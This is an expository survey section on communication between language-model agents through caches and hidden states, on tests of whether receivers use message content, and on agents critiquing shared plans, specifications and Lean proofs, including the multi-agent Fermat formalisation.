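Hidden states tolerated replacement better. In a similar test, Deng and colleagues replaced the receiver's hidden states where the answer was missing with those from the copy that had read the answer. Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 56.7% without training, compared with 74.2% for reading the full passage. They suggest that hidden states tolerate errors better because the next layer processes them before any softmax, so a small error stays small. Accuracy hardly changed when they altered hidden states until the cosine similarity to the originals fell to 0.90, whereas altered keys failed even at about 0.995.

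The researchers describe replacement as matching the 74.2% ceiling, but their measure of replacement counts only the questions the receiver could answer from the full passage, so its ceiling would be 100%. They also told the program exactly which hidden states to overwrite, which a working system would have to find for itself.

Replacing a cache sometimes works, so the advice in the study's title, to add to caches and replace activations, is too strong as a general rule about caches. Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, put the cache of Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-4B without any translation, since the two models' caches have the same shape. The smaller model scored 83.5% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 87.0% with its own cache. When the larger model used the smaller one's cache, its score fell from 91.2% to 39.2%, and two smaller Qwen3 models did no better than guessing with each other's caches.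 An equal blend of the two larger models' caches raised Qwen3-4B's score to 91.5%. Replacement may have sometimes worked for Khare because the caches came from the same text, while Deng's substitute keys came from other texts. Chen's cache-only results show that training can also make replacement work.

### Crossing between model families

Deng and colleagues had no success passing caches between model families. With GPT-Neo-1.3B as the sender and Qwen as the receiver, the receiver got 8.0% right using their best method of adding the sender's cache. It got 8.5% right when the sender had read the passage with the blank, so the cache conveyed nothing useful. Chen and colleagues passed caches from Mistral-7B to Qwen3-4B, which scored 65.0% on GSM8K from the cache alone and 90.4% when it also had the question.

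The amount of training is a likely reason for the difference. Deng and colleagues converted GPT-Neo's keys with a fixed linear map fitted on 40 examples, then trained the receiver's adjustments on 200 questions. Chen and colleagues trained a separate nonlinear network for every group of keys and values, using 30,000 steps on a pool of 500,000 general texts and 2,000 more steps on over 10,000 worked solutions. The sender models and the tasks also differed, so training may not be the whole explanation. But the failure in Deng's study shows only that a simple, lightly trained translation didn't work.

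Even the better translation didn't generalise very well. When Qwen had only Mistral's cache, it did worse than with Mistral's text message on all three benchmarks outside the training tasks. On MedQA, for example, it scored 41.0% with the cache and 51.8% with the text message.

Small differences between models can matter even within a family. Deng and colleagues trained a receiver to read caches from its own copies. It could also read caches from a version trained to follow instructions, which had a cosine similarity of 0.9994 to its own. It failed with caches from a version trained for programming, where the similarity was 0.9933. Chen's method needs a separate translator for each pair of models in each direction, so ten different models that all exchange caches would need 90 translators.

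### Whether internal states convey more than text

A hidden state can hold more information than a text token. Zou and colleagues calculate that fully expressing one latent thought from Qwen3-8B could take about 377 tokens, under certain assumptions about how the model represents concepts. Like Liu's comparison of bits, this figure measures only capacity. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* examined the hidden states in a four-agent system and found most of the available space effectively unused.

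Wenzel (2026) tested the idea directly in *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents*, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a hidden state as a combination of a few features chosen from a large set. After a message went through text and back, 88% of the original features were gone and different ones had replaced them. A simple classifier identified the concept involved 99.4% of the time from the sparse features and 80.4% of the time from the text channel.

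Despite this, agents using the latent channel never did better than agents using text, though they matched them on tasks about concepts in different languages. Adding latent features to a text message didn't help either. Wenzel concludes that the lost features mostly or entirely described surface form. For example, "Roadworks block Mill Bridge until noon" and "Mill Bridge is shut all morning" may well activate different features, but they lead to the same route. Wenzel had expected the opposite result, and suggests that tasks with more complex concepts might still show an advantage.

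The experiments in which caches beat text do not establish a general advantage for caches. Extra training could explain many of those gains, and the text messages were sometimes short or left out the question. Even so, Khare's larger model did better on all four benchmarks with just a one-sentence hint from the smaller model than with the best blend of their caches.

Speed is a clearer benefit. In one of Fu's tests, Cache-to-Cache took 0.4 seconds per question and text took 1.6. But Chen and colleagues estimate that each cache message takes up 27 to 30 MB, compared with 3 to 4 kB for text. This may not matter on one machine, but sending 30 MB over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take 2.4 seconds. Tampering is also harder to notice because people can't read caches. According to Liu, developers have largely settled on using text where people need to check the content, such as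 final answers and their justifications, and latent messages for intermediate exchanges between agents.

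## Whether the receiver uses what it is sent

A receiver can do better with a message than without one even if nothing in the message was useful. Suppose A sends B the cache it computed from the council's notice, and B then picks Station Road. B may have learned about the roadworks from the cache. Or the extra input may have changed B's behaviour in some general way, such as making it reason for longer, in which case a cache computed from a weather report would have worked just as well. Sending B that cache instead would show which explanation is right.

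### Swapping the message

The idea comes from research on simpler agents that invent their own signals during training. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where a message reflects something about the sender, from positive listening, where it affects what the receiver does. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out that a receiver could ignore even a very informative message, so positive signalling doesn't guarantee positive listening.

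With language models, the test uses one set of questions and three conditions. The receiver gets the message made for each question (the right message), a message made for another question (the wrong message), or no message. Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, define two differences between the scores:

system gain = accuracy with the right message − accuracy with no message

pairing gain = accuracy with the right message − accuracy with the wrong message

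The wrong message has the same form as the right one and enters the receiver in the same way, so the pairing gain measures the effect of the content. For a receiver that gets 50% of questions right alone, the main possibilities are:

| Right message | Wrong message | System gain | Pairing gain | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 20 | 20 | The content helps |
| 70% | 70% | 20 | 0 | Any message helps equally |
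| 50% | 30% | 0 | 20 | Wrong content harms, but right content doesn't help |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | The message has no effect on accuracy |

The third row shows why the pairing gain isn't enough by itself. The pairing gain equals the system gain plus the harm done by a wrong message (accuracy with no message minus accuracy with the wrong one), so it can be large just because wrong messages mislead the system.

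### Gains that survive the swap

Wu and colleagues ran this test on Cache-to-Cache, using the translator its developers released for sending from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the receiver scored 39.08% alone, 54.52% with the right message and 54.10% with the wrong one. The system gain was therefore 15.44 points, and the pairing gain was 0.42 points, or five questions out of 1,172. On two other benchmarks, the system gains were 12.29 and 13.40 points, and the pairing gains were −0.47 points and zero.

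To check that this result didn't depend on one particular translator, the researchers trained their own with the published method. In 13 of 20 tests, the pairing gain could have been zero, and the largest was 2.8 points. For LatentMAS on ARC-Challenge, the system gain was 4.86 points and the pairing gain was 0.60.

Cache-to-Cache can raise accuracy without the receiver using the message's content, because of how the translator is trained. Training adjusts the translator to improve the receiver's answers, and some of those adjustments help with every question, such as making the receiver more likely to answer with one of the listed options. The translator also takes the receiver's own cache as an input, so it can learn to improve that cache without using the sender's. When Wu and colleagues replaced the translator's output with an average over messages for other questions, the receiver kept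 93% to 96% of its accuracy.

Fu and colleagues had tried to rule out this explanation by training the receiver by itself on the same data. It did worse than with Cache-to-Cache, so they concluded that the gains didn't come purely from extra trainable capacity. But the two systems were trained separately, and one may have learned a more helpful general adjustment. The swap is a better test because it changes only the message.

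LatentMAS has no trained translator, so something else must explain its gains. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) found that much of an 11-point gain on medical exam questions may have come from better formatting. Qwen3-8B scored 64.2% alone, 75.2% with the right cache and 74.8% with another question's cache. Alone, it often didn't put its answer in the required format, and the marking program couldn't read 554 of its 2,500 replies, compared with 34 when it had the right cache. Among the readable replies, Qwen3-8B was right more often alone (82%) than with the right cache (76%), though the unreadable replies may have been to harder questions.

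### Effects that cancel out

A small system gain can also hide larger effects. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, audited LatentMAS in July 2026 with four message settings: no message, a message made for another question, the sender's message for the current question, and a message that the receiver made for itself with the same amount of computation. The first three give these results, in percentage points:

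| Model and benchmark (number of questions) | Wrong message minus no message | Pairing gain | System gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K (100) | −6.17 | +5.17 | −1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K (60) | +3.96 | −2.29 | +1.67 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 (60) | +8.33 | +6.67 | +15.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 (40) | +8.13 | +1.88 | +10.00 |

The first two columns add up to the third, apart from rounding. In the first row, receiving any cache lowered the smaller model's score by about six points, and the right content recovered five of them. Someone who saw only the system gain would conclude that the message had almost no effect.

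The fourth setting tests whether useful content had to come from another agent. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B did 2 points worse with the sender's message than with its own, a difference that could be chance. So although the sender's message was better than one about a different question, the receiver could apparently have produced one just as good itself. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B did 10 points better with the sender's message than with its own, but that is only four of 40 questions.

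Zhang and Emu also measured how much each message changed the receiver's probabilities for its first word. Large changes didn't reliably come with better accuracy, so a receiver can react strongly to a message without benefiting from it.

Cheng and colleagues ran a larger audit in August, with 500 questions per benchmark and five runs of each. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B's pairing gain was 1.52 points, which suggests the 5.17 in the smaller study was too high. Across three sizes of Qwen3 and three benchmarks, the pairing gains ranged from −0.44 to 1.52 points. The data ruled out gains above 2.8 points, the average advantage over text claimed for LatentMAS.

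The audits disagree about LatentMAS's system gain. With Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge, Wu and colleagues measured a gain of 4.86 points and Cheng and colleagues a loss of 7.36. They used different questions and may have arranged the agents differently. But their pairing gains were close (0.60 and 0.20), so we can be more confident that content mattered little than about whether the system helps.

### When the receiver needs the message

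In these tests the receiver could see the whole question, so the pairing gain could be near zero either because the cache fails to deliver its content or because the receiver can work out that content alone. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* provides some evidence for the second explanation. It found that the hidden states of four cooperating agents contained largely the same information, and that signs of whether an answer was correct were just as present in a single agent.

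To separate the two causes, Cheng and colleagues gave the sender four made-up facts that the receiver couldn't see. Each said that some invented name "keeps signal word" followed by another invented word. The receiver then had to choose which of the four names went with a given word. When it received the facts as ordinary text, it was right almost every time. With caches, the results were:

| Method | Right cache | Another question's cache |
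|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 11% |
| KVComm, which passes on only some layers | 32% | 23% |
| Cache-to-Cache | 23% | 23% |

LatentMAS can therefore deliver content between copies of the same model. When its receiver was given the cache for a different question, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing because it used the facts in that cache, and 64% of its answers were correct for the other question. The content made little difference on the ordinary benchmarks because the receiver didn't need it.

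Cheng and colleagues found that Cache-to-Cache delivered no detectable content even when the receiver needed it, and the result was the same when they put the facts into prose. This isn't quite a fair test of the method, which its developers designed for two models that read the same text. The test also covered only one released translator, for a pair of models that the original study had barely covered.

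### Sending a draft answer

Wu's team blamed the problem partly on what the sender transmits. In Cache-to-Cache, the sender reads the question but doesn't answer it. Since each token's keys and values depend only on that token and earlier ones, those for the question can't contain anything the sender would work out while answering.

In Draft-KV, the sender writes a draft answer of up to 512 tokens and passes on only the keys and values computed for the draft. Linear maps convert these to the receiver's format at four layers. The receiver reads them in a separate attention step and adds the result to its own computation, leaving its cache unchanged. Both models' weights stay fixed, and the maps have about a million trainable parameters, 348 times fewer than the Cache-to-Cache translator.

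Training adjusts the linear maps in three stages. In the first, the receiver has to reproduce a hidden text word for word from the sender's keys and values, which it can't do without reading them. In the second, it answers general requests with the help of the sender's drafts, some of which are wrong. In the third, it practises on science questions, with a penalty if a wrong message makes the correct answer much less likely than no message would.

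With Qwen3-8B as the sender and Qwen2.5-0.5B as the receiver, accuracy on MMLU-Redux was 78.04% with the right message, 36.40% with the wrong one and 37.45% with none. So:

system gain = 78.04 − 37.45 = 40.59 points

pairing gain = 78.04 − 36.40 = 41.64 points

A wrong message lowered the score by only 1.05 points, so almost all of the pairing gain came from right messages helping. Both gains were positive on all five benchmarks for all seven pairs of models.

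A further experiment supports the explanation about drafts. Wu and colleagues retrained the system to send the keys and values for the question instead, using a smaller sender, Qwen3-1.7B. On ARC-Challenge, the system gain fell from 43.43 to 9.73 points and the pairing gain from 45.90 to 0.17. Training can therefore produce a system gain of 9.73 points even when the message's content makes almost no difference.

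They also removed the penalty for being misled. The pairing gain rose to 47.02 points, but accuracy with the right message fell by 0.59. A developer who looked only at the pairing gain would have thought the system had improved.

A stronger sender helped the receiver much more with Draft-KV than with Cache-to-Cache. On its own, an 8-billion-parameter sender scored 29.85 points higher on MMLU-Redux than a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Replacing the smaller sender with the larger one raised the receiver's score by 31.93 points with Draft-KV and 3.54 points with Cache-to-Cache.

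But Draft-KV loses the speed that made caches attractive. In one test it took 12.0 seconds per question, nearly all of it spent writing the draft, compared with 11.9 seconds for sending the same draft as text and 0.1 for Cache-to-Cache. Draft-KV was more accurate than text in 33 of 35 comparisons, by 5.85 points on average. However, the receiver had no training in using text drafts, so the result doesn't show that keys and values are a better medium.

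### Changing a single fact

A wrong message might lower accuracy just by confusing the receiver. Changing one fact in the sender's context is a more precise test, because researchers can predict which new answer the receiver should give if it uses the message.

In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (October 2026), Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues tested whether the receiver used the sender's message by replacing it with a wrong one or removing it. The agents were diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in and revise them over several passes. The sender compressed its internal state into four lists of 128 numbers each, and a small trained network fed these to the receiver. Each question required following a chain of two to four facts, some known only to the sender and others only to the receiver. The receiver answered 72.9% of questions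 correctly with the right message, 9.3% with a wrong one and 8.6% with none.

The researchers then changed a fact that only the sender had, without changing anything the receiver could read. The receiver's answer changed in 89.4% of cases, and in 72.9% it was the answer the new fact implied. This is strong evidence that the receiver used the fact itself.

In a second task, one agent knew which of ten slots in a table to look up, and the other had the table but didn't know which slot to read. The first agent had to send a request before the second could send a useful reply. The first agent was always right with both messages, but with a single message just before the answer it was right 10.8% of the time, about as often as with none.

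On school science questions that needed two facts, one held by each agent, the receiver scored 72.6% alone, 80.8% with four rounds of right messages and 46.8% with wrong ones. Right messages therefore raised the score by 8.2 points over working alone (the system gain) and by 34.0 points over wrong messages (the pairing gain). The harm done by wrong messages accounts for 25.8 points of the pairing gain. A single late exchange scored higher than four rounds, at 87.8%, perhaps because each agent could make sense of its own fact before receiving any messages.

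These messages worked only after training for each task, and an early attempt to reuse them on other tasks had no detectable benefit. For the science questions, the training also encouraged the sender to keep the label of the correct answer in its message. The message may therefore have conveyed the sender's choice of answer more than the fact behind it.

*LatBridge* (2026) reports a related test that replaced more and more of a message with parts of another task's message. When the whole message was replaced, Llama receivers' scores fell from 10.0% to 0.8% in one comparison and from 21.8% to 6.5% in another. The receivers clearly depended on the content, though the wrong message itself may again have caused some of the fall.

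### Repeating an answer and reasoning together

A receiver can use a message fully and still add nothing to it. If A works out the whole route and B repeats it, B's answer depends entirely on A's message, so the system gain and the pairing gain are both large. But the two assistants do no better than A would alone.

A test of joint reasoning therefore also has to compare the pair with its better member working alone. In the Draft-KV example, Qwen3-8B scored 75.04% by itself. A receiver that repeated Qwen3-8B's answers would have had a system gain of 37.59 points, so the reported gain of 40.59 points is only 3.00 points more than repetition would achieve.

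Wu and colleagues argue that the receiver does more than repeat the sender's answers. With Qwen3-1.7B as the sender, the receiver was right on 58 of the 241 ARC-Challenge questions that the sender got wrong, and wrong on only 10 of the 931 that the sender got right. In one question, a student notices that the grass is wet but the streets are dry. The sender's draft gave rain as the cause. The receiver correctly chose condensation both when working alone and when given the draft's keys and values, but switched to rain when given the draft as text.

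This is some evidence that the receiver uses judgement, but other explanations could account for part of it. The sender's score depends on the answer written in its draft, and a draft that reached the 512-token limit might not have stated one. The keys and values could also favour the right option even when the draft ended with the wrong letter. In either case, the receiver would be recovering something the sender had already worked out.

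### Splitting the evidence

Giving each model different evidence reduces both problems. The receiver needs the sender's facts, so it is less likely to succeed if it ignores the message. The sender also lacks some of the evidence it needs, so repeating the sender's answer is less likely to be enough.

Wu and colleagues split the relevant evidence for questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA at random between the two models. Unlike the HotpotQA tests of caches described earlier, this one used an interface that hadn't trained on that dataset. The table shows how often the answer exactly matched the correct one on HotpotQA:

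| Sender and receiver | Sender alone | Receiver alone | Draft as text | Draft-KV, right message | Draft-KV, wrong message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.9% | 32.3% | 13.2% | 21.9% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen2.5-0.5B | 21.2% | 32.3% | 22.7% | 35.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen2.5-0.5B | 29.0% | 32.3% | 28.6% | 40.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B to Qwen2.5-0.5B | 35.2% | 32.3% | 34.6% | 42.5% | 15.1% |
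| Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-4B | 35.2% | 42.7% | 41.7% | 45.1% | 37.9% |

Across both datasets and all seven pairs, Draft-KV beat the better of the two models in 7 of 14 comparisons. In six of the others the receiver did better alone, and in one the sender did. The weakest senders did the most harm. The average system gain was 2.5 points and the average pairing gain was 13.5, so most of the pairing gain came from the harm done by wrong messages.

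In one successful combination, the question asked who created the show on which parody advertisements for the "Happy Fun Ball" appeared. The sender had evidence that the show was *Saturday Night Live*, and the receiver had evidence that Lorne Michaels created it. Working alone, the sender answered "Lorne Balfe", a film composer, and the receiver answered "Saturday Night Live". With the right message, the receiver answered "Lorne Michaels", which neither model could have justified from its own evidence.

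A pair of models can score higher than either model alone without combining evidence in this way. If the models succeed on different questions, the receiver can beat both by choosing well between their two answers. Questions that the pair gets right but both models get wrong alone are better evidence of combining. Wu and colleagues describe four such questions but don't count them across the datasets.

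The comparison with text also covers only messages containing the sender's draft, which may leave out facts from the sender's evidence. The experiment had no condition in which the sender forwarded its half of the evidence, which is the obvious approach when the evidence is only a few sentences long. Forwarding worked almost perfectly in the test with made-up names.

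## Criticising a shared plan, program or proof

When agents A and B share a written plan, a program or a proof, both can read it, point to a specific part, such as an error, and change that part. If they disagree, software can sometimes determine which of them is right. B can also use a cache that A sends, but it can't point to the place where the cache is wrong.

### An objection to one step

Suppose A has drafted this plan for a parcel that has to be in a shop's storeroom by ten:

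| Step | What must be true first | What the step makes true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Load the parcel | The van and the parcel are at the depot | The parcel is in the van |
| 2. Drive to the shop owner's office | The van is at the depot | The van is at the office |
| 3. Collect the storeroom key | The van is at the office | The driver has the key |
| 4. Drive over Mill Bridge to the shop | The van is at the office and the bridge is open | The van is at the shop |
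| 5. Unlock the storeroom | The van is at the shop and the driver has the key | The storeroom is open |
| 6. Unload the parcel | The van is at the shop, the parcel is in it, the storeroom is open and it is before ten | The parcel is in the storeroom |

Researchers in automated planning call the middle column preconditions and the last column effects. A precondition holds if it was true at the start or an earlier step made it true, and no step since then has made it false.

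B objects that step 5 will fail because the driver has no key. A can show this is wrong, since step 3 supplies the key and step 4 doesn't take it away. B then objects that step 4 will fail because roadworks block the bridge until noon and no step reopens it. This time B is right, so A replaces the step with a drive along Station Road. The new step has the same effect, but it takes 30 minutes instead of 15, which could make step 6 fail. If the van leaves the office at 9:20, it arrives at 9:50 and the plan still works. A simple program could make all these checks, so neither agent has to trust the other's judgement.

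Now suppose A has the council's notice, and B has a message from a driver who says he crossed the bridge this morning. The agents agree about the plan. Step 4 works if the bridge is open and fails if it is closed, but they can't find out which is true by rereading the plan. They need either evidence from outside it, such as a picture from a traffic camera, or a plan that works in both cases, such as taking Station Road.

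A joint plan requires more than each member having the same plan on file. In *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action* (1996), Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus propose that a group has a full shared plan when its members are committed to the joint action, agree on the steps, and have assigned each step to someone who is able and intends to do it. The members must also mutually believe all this, much as in Clark's common ground. They need to know that a colleague has a way to carry out a step, but not what it is. If some of this is still missing, the group has a partial shared plan and a commitment to complete it.

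Grosz and Kraus also distinguish intending to do something from intending that something happen. B has a reason to mention that A's bridge is closed if it intends that the parcel arrive, but not if it only intends to do its own steps. Nobody can read such intentions directly from a language model's transcript, but designers can build in some of the behaviour these intentions would produce, for example by giving the system a list of unassigned steps and an instruction to report obstacles.

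### What a critic can find wrong

The kind of shared object determines which faults a critic can point to and what could settle the dispute:

| Shared object | A fault to point to | What can settle it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan in prose | A missing or impossible step | Usually another reader's judgement | Whether both agents read the words the same way |
| Causal diagram | A missing or reversed arrow | Data or an experiment | Causes that nobody measured |
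| Program that simulates the domain | A wrong result for a known case | Running it and comparing with observations | Whether it is right in untested cases |
| Formal specification | A wrong result it permits, or a right one it forbids | A logic solver or worked examples | Whether it states what the user wanted |
| Machine-checked proof | A step that doesn't follow | The proof checker | Whether the theorem means what its author intended |

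An error in prose can go unnoticed by everyone who worked on the text. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a mathematician describes uploading some classic papers to Fable and ChatGPT and having them write an exposition of the theory together. A team converting mathematics into computer-checked form then found an explicit counterexample to one of the exposition's claims. The two models' agreement had not exposed the error, but a single counterexample was enough to disprove the claim.

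In a causal diagram, an arrow from "roadworks" to "late deliveries" means that the first causes the second. *Causal MAS* (Bazgir, Habibdoust and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems in which language models draw and correct such diagrams. In one system, an agent defends a diagram, another attacks it and a third judges. Another system fits a statistical model to data after each change, which gives the critic firmer evidence than a judge's opinion. But if the data only show that two things occur together, they can fit an arrow in either direction equally well. A third system, which plays Minecraft, avoids this problem by experimenting. It removes an item and checks whether an action that supposedly needs it still works.

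Agents can test a program by running it, but passing the tests doesn't rule out other faults. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. The agents worked in parallel on one shared body of code, and their 100,000-line compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. Linux is a demanding test because it contains a huge amount of code that the agents didn't write.

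Some subjects are easier to put into an explicit model than others. *Semantic Modeling for World-Centered Architectures* (Mantsivoda and Gavrilina, 2026) proposes that agents share a model of what exists, how things are related, which states are possible, which actions are allowed, what each action changes and which rules apply. They argue that this suits companies and financial systems, whose objects and rules are known and change slowly. It is poorly suited to driving on open roads, where the main difficulty is working out what is present. This is a design argument, not an experimental result, but it fits the bridge example, where the agents had a good plan and lacked an observation.

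### How well models find faults

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Editing World Model*, trained a model to criticise another agent's steps before the agent carried them out. The critic reads the task, the history and the proposed step, and labels the step as critical, exploratory or noisy. A noisy step is one unlikely to help, for instance because it relies on an assumption the evidence has already contradicted.

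The trained critic scored a macro-F1 of 70.5% on 3,000 steps from web searches, command-line tasks and software projects, compared with 59.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best general-purpose model. Macro-F1 falls when a critic misses bad steps or marks good ones as bad, so even the trained critic often made one of these mistakes. It scored lowest on searches, at 60.9%, and highest on software, at 77.8%. The labels used as correct answers are uncertain, because they came from models that were given the outcome of each attempt.

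The researchers then compared several ways of using a critic, always with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the agent:

| | Web search (BrowseComp) | Command line (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | Building software (Doc2Repo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 40.9% | 37.1% | 42.8% |
| Trained critic gives hints | 41.8% | 39.3% | 43.2% |
| Trained critic rewrites random steps | 44.1% | 40.8% | 43.9% |
| Trained critic rewrites steps it labels noisy | 48.1% | 48.3% | 48.9% |
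| DeepSeek-V4-Pro as critic | 47.4% | 45.7% | 46.3% |
| The agent's own model as critic | 39.3% | 30.7% | 44.4% |

Hints from the critic barely helped, though its rewritten steps helped a good deal. Rewriting random steps produced between a fifth and just under half of the full gain, so the rest came from choosing the right steps to change. But a critic that rewrites steps does part of the work itself, so the gain doesn't show that the agent understood the objection. Without the extra training, the agent's own model did harm as a critic on two of the three benchmarks. Even the trained critic, which was built from that model, gave only limited gains on command-line and software tasks when the agent was the stronger Qwen3.5-Plus.

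According to Ghanem, automated systems working without human help in the final of a 2025 DARPA competition found 54 of 63 security flaws planted in code and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those they found. They also found 18 previously unknown real flaws. These figures don't include false alarms, which make a critic less useful because people have to investigate them.

A model that judges code only by reading it can be swayed by irrelevant changes. In earlier tests that Ghanem reviews, changing the names in a program reversed GPT-4's verdict about one time in six, and adding unrelated library functions did so about one time in four. Newer models may be steadier. Tests that run the program avoid the naming problem, because changing names consistently doesn't affect the result.

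Models can also write the tests, for example as contracts, which are conditions that a program's results must meet and that a computer can check each time the program runs. A contract raises a false alarm if it rejects a correct result and misses a fault if it accepts a wrong one. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, cite an evaluation in which GPT-5 wrote contracts for short Python programs. Of the contracts that raised no false alarms, only 39.5% rejected every faulty version of the program.

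### One specification in two languages

In their own study, from October 2026, Dai and colleagues try to catch mistakes in the specification itself. One of their tasks is to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is none. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, counting positions from zero, the answer is 1. Qwen3.6-Flash wrote 30 specifications of this task. The most common version appeared eight times and allowed −1 for any list, while the correct one appeared only five times. Choosing by vote would therefore select the wrong specification, and a faulty program that returned −1 for this list would pass.

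To make such a shared mistake less likely, Dai and colleagues have the model write the specification in two small formal languages built for each task. A program makes these languages by cutting the model's first attempts into pieces in two ways. For example, suppose one attempt has the form "P and (Q or R)". The first language might have one phrase for "P and …" and another for "Q or R". The second might have the phrase "… and (… or R)", with P and Q as separate pieces. Both can express the whole formula, but the model has to assemble it differently in each. Every phrase stands for ordinary logic, so a solver can check whether the specifications in the two languages are equivalent, and the method accepts only those that are.

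The researchers tested GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash, the latter with and without its thinking mode. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, two wrong specifications were equivalent in 10.07% of cases when both were in the same standard language, and in 5.72% when they were in the two special languages. On the easier HumanEval+, the rate fell only from 25.23% to 21.88%. Using the two special languages made shared mistakes less common, but many remained, as one would expect when the same model writes both versions and both languages are derived from the same first attempts.

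The specifications that the method accepted were right more often than those chosen by a vote. With GPT-5.4 mini on LiveCodeBench, 50.4% passed all the checks, compared with 26.4% for voting. About half were still wrong, perhaps partly because the method needs only one match. Ten attempts in each language make 100 pairs, so a wrong specification has many chances to match another.

Across the models, the method accepted a specification for only 8.8% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, while voting did so for 48.8%. But the models' first attempts included a correct specification for only 13.0% of the tasks, so many of the specifications that voting accepted must have been wrong. Using two languages took 1.4 times as many tokens as voting. The share of correct specifications fell by 15% when the program built each language from a separate half of the first attempts, without ensuring that the two had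 different structures.

In one case, comparing specifications in the two languages exposed an ambiguity in the task description. The task was to say whether a word, or any rotation of it ("bca" is a rotation of "abc"), appears inside another, and the description didn't cover an empty word. Eight of ten specifications in one language gave "no" for an empty word, while all ten in the other gave "yes". A solver can prove that these specifications differ, but it can't determine which answer the user wanted. Ghanem argues that people must keep the authority to decide what a specification should require.

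### Agents working on one proof

In mathematics, agents can have their work checked much more strictly. Lean is a language for writing proofs in full detail, and its checking program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents used Lean to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. They worked for 11 days, following a simplified version of the proof that Andrew Wiles published in 1995. The final proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

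The first attempts failed. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively, and DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they duplicated work. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform built by a group at Columbia University.

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that keeps a theorem's statement separate from its proof. An agent that can't prove a hard theorem directly can prove it from simpler statements that are still open, and other agents can then work on those. A shared graph records which statements depend on which. Since a published statement can't change, agents can rely on it without reading its proof, much as group members in Grosz and Kraus's account can rely on a colleague's step without knowing how the colleague will do it. An agent that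 thinks a statement is false can submit a proof of its negation, and Lean checks whether that proof is valid.

Agents also reviewed one another's statements. Lean would never accept a proof of a false statement, but agents could waste days trying to prove one, so other agents usually checked a statement before work on it began. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, reports that on the last day one reviewer approved a false lemma because it had argued about a case without computing it. A second agent did the computation and found a counterexample before anyone had tried to prove the lemma.

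That evening, an agent objected to another lemma that had passed review. The reviewer had assumed that if r × f = r × g, then f = g. This works for ordinary numbers unless r is zero, but not in every mathematical system. On a clock face, for instance, doubling 1 o'clock and doubling 7 o'clock both give 2 o'clock. The reviewer rechecked its argument, found the mistake and decided to post a correction. Here the transcript does show why the reviewer changed its mind, because the objection contained a reason that anyone can verify. But Claude chose most of the excerpts in the timeline, so they can't show how often reviewers missed errors or objected wrongly.

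People contributed little mathematics. They wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally told the agents what to work on first, in messages such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

When the platform marked the theorem as proved, one agent told the project's readers that the proof still needed an independent check. The platform had compared each proof only with the statements it relied on, so two proofs that each assumed the other's conclusion could both have passed. The team recompiled all the theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single project, which would have failed if anything remained unproved. A separate tool confirmed that the final statement was the intended one, and a second checker, written independently of Lean's kernel, accepted the whole proof.

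The agents shared the graph of statements better than they shared their code. By Claude's own assessment, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files duplicated material elsewhere in the project, and more than 300 files redeclared the same basic lemma.

Anthropic later repeated the task with 1,000 agents and no special platform, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). One agent led and 999 helped. Within ten minutes the leader had set up a shared database for plans, notes, tasks and finished work. It first assigned a group of 16 or 17 helpers to each of 60 statements, but after about 27 minutes they had proved only three. The leader then postponed the 47 that helpers thought were too hard to prove in the time allowed and assigned nearly all the helpers to the remaining ten, which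 they finished in about 70 minutes.

Later, helpers began to create and claim subtasks without waiting for the leader. For the hardest part, which one agent had given less than a 1% chance of success, about 750 helpers split the work into 2,418 subtasks, some of them ten levels deep. The whole proof took 28.7 hours and was a seventh as long as the first. These agents had a large head start, though, because they received the 60 statements, the definitions and 47 lemmas from the earlier work. They also ran on a newer model, so the comparison doesn't show that the leader's database was better than Prove2Me.

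Axiom Math used agents to translate the Stacks Project, a mathematical reference work of about 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean. Its results build on one another, so the agents had to keep the definitions consistent. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, quotes an Axiom employee as saying that the company imposed a loose hierarchy and that the agents found their own tasks. As in the larger Fermat run, they could do this without a leader approving each piece of work, because Lean would check the result.

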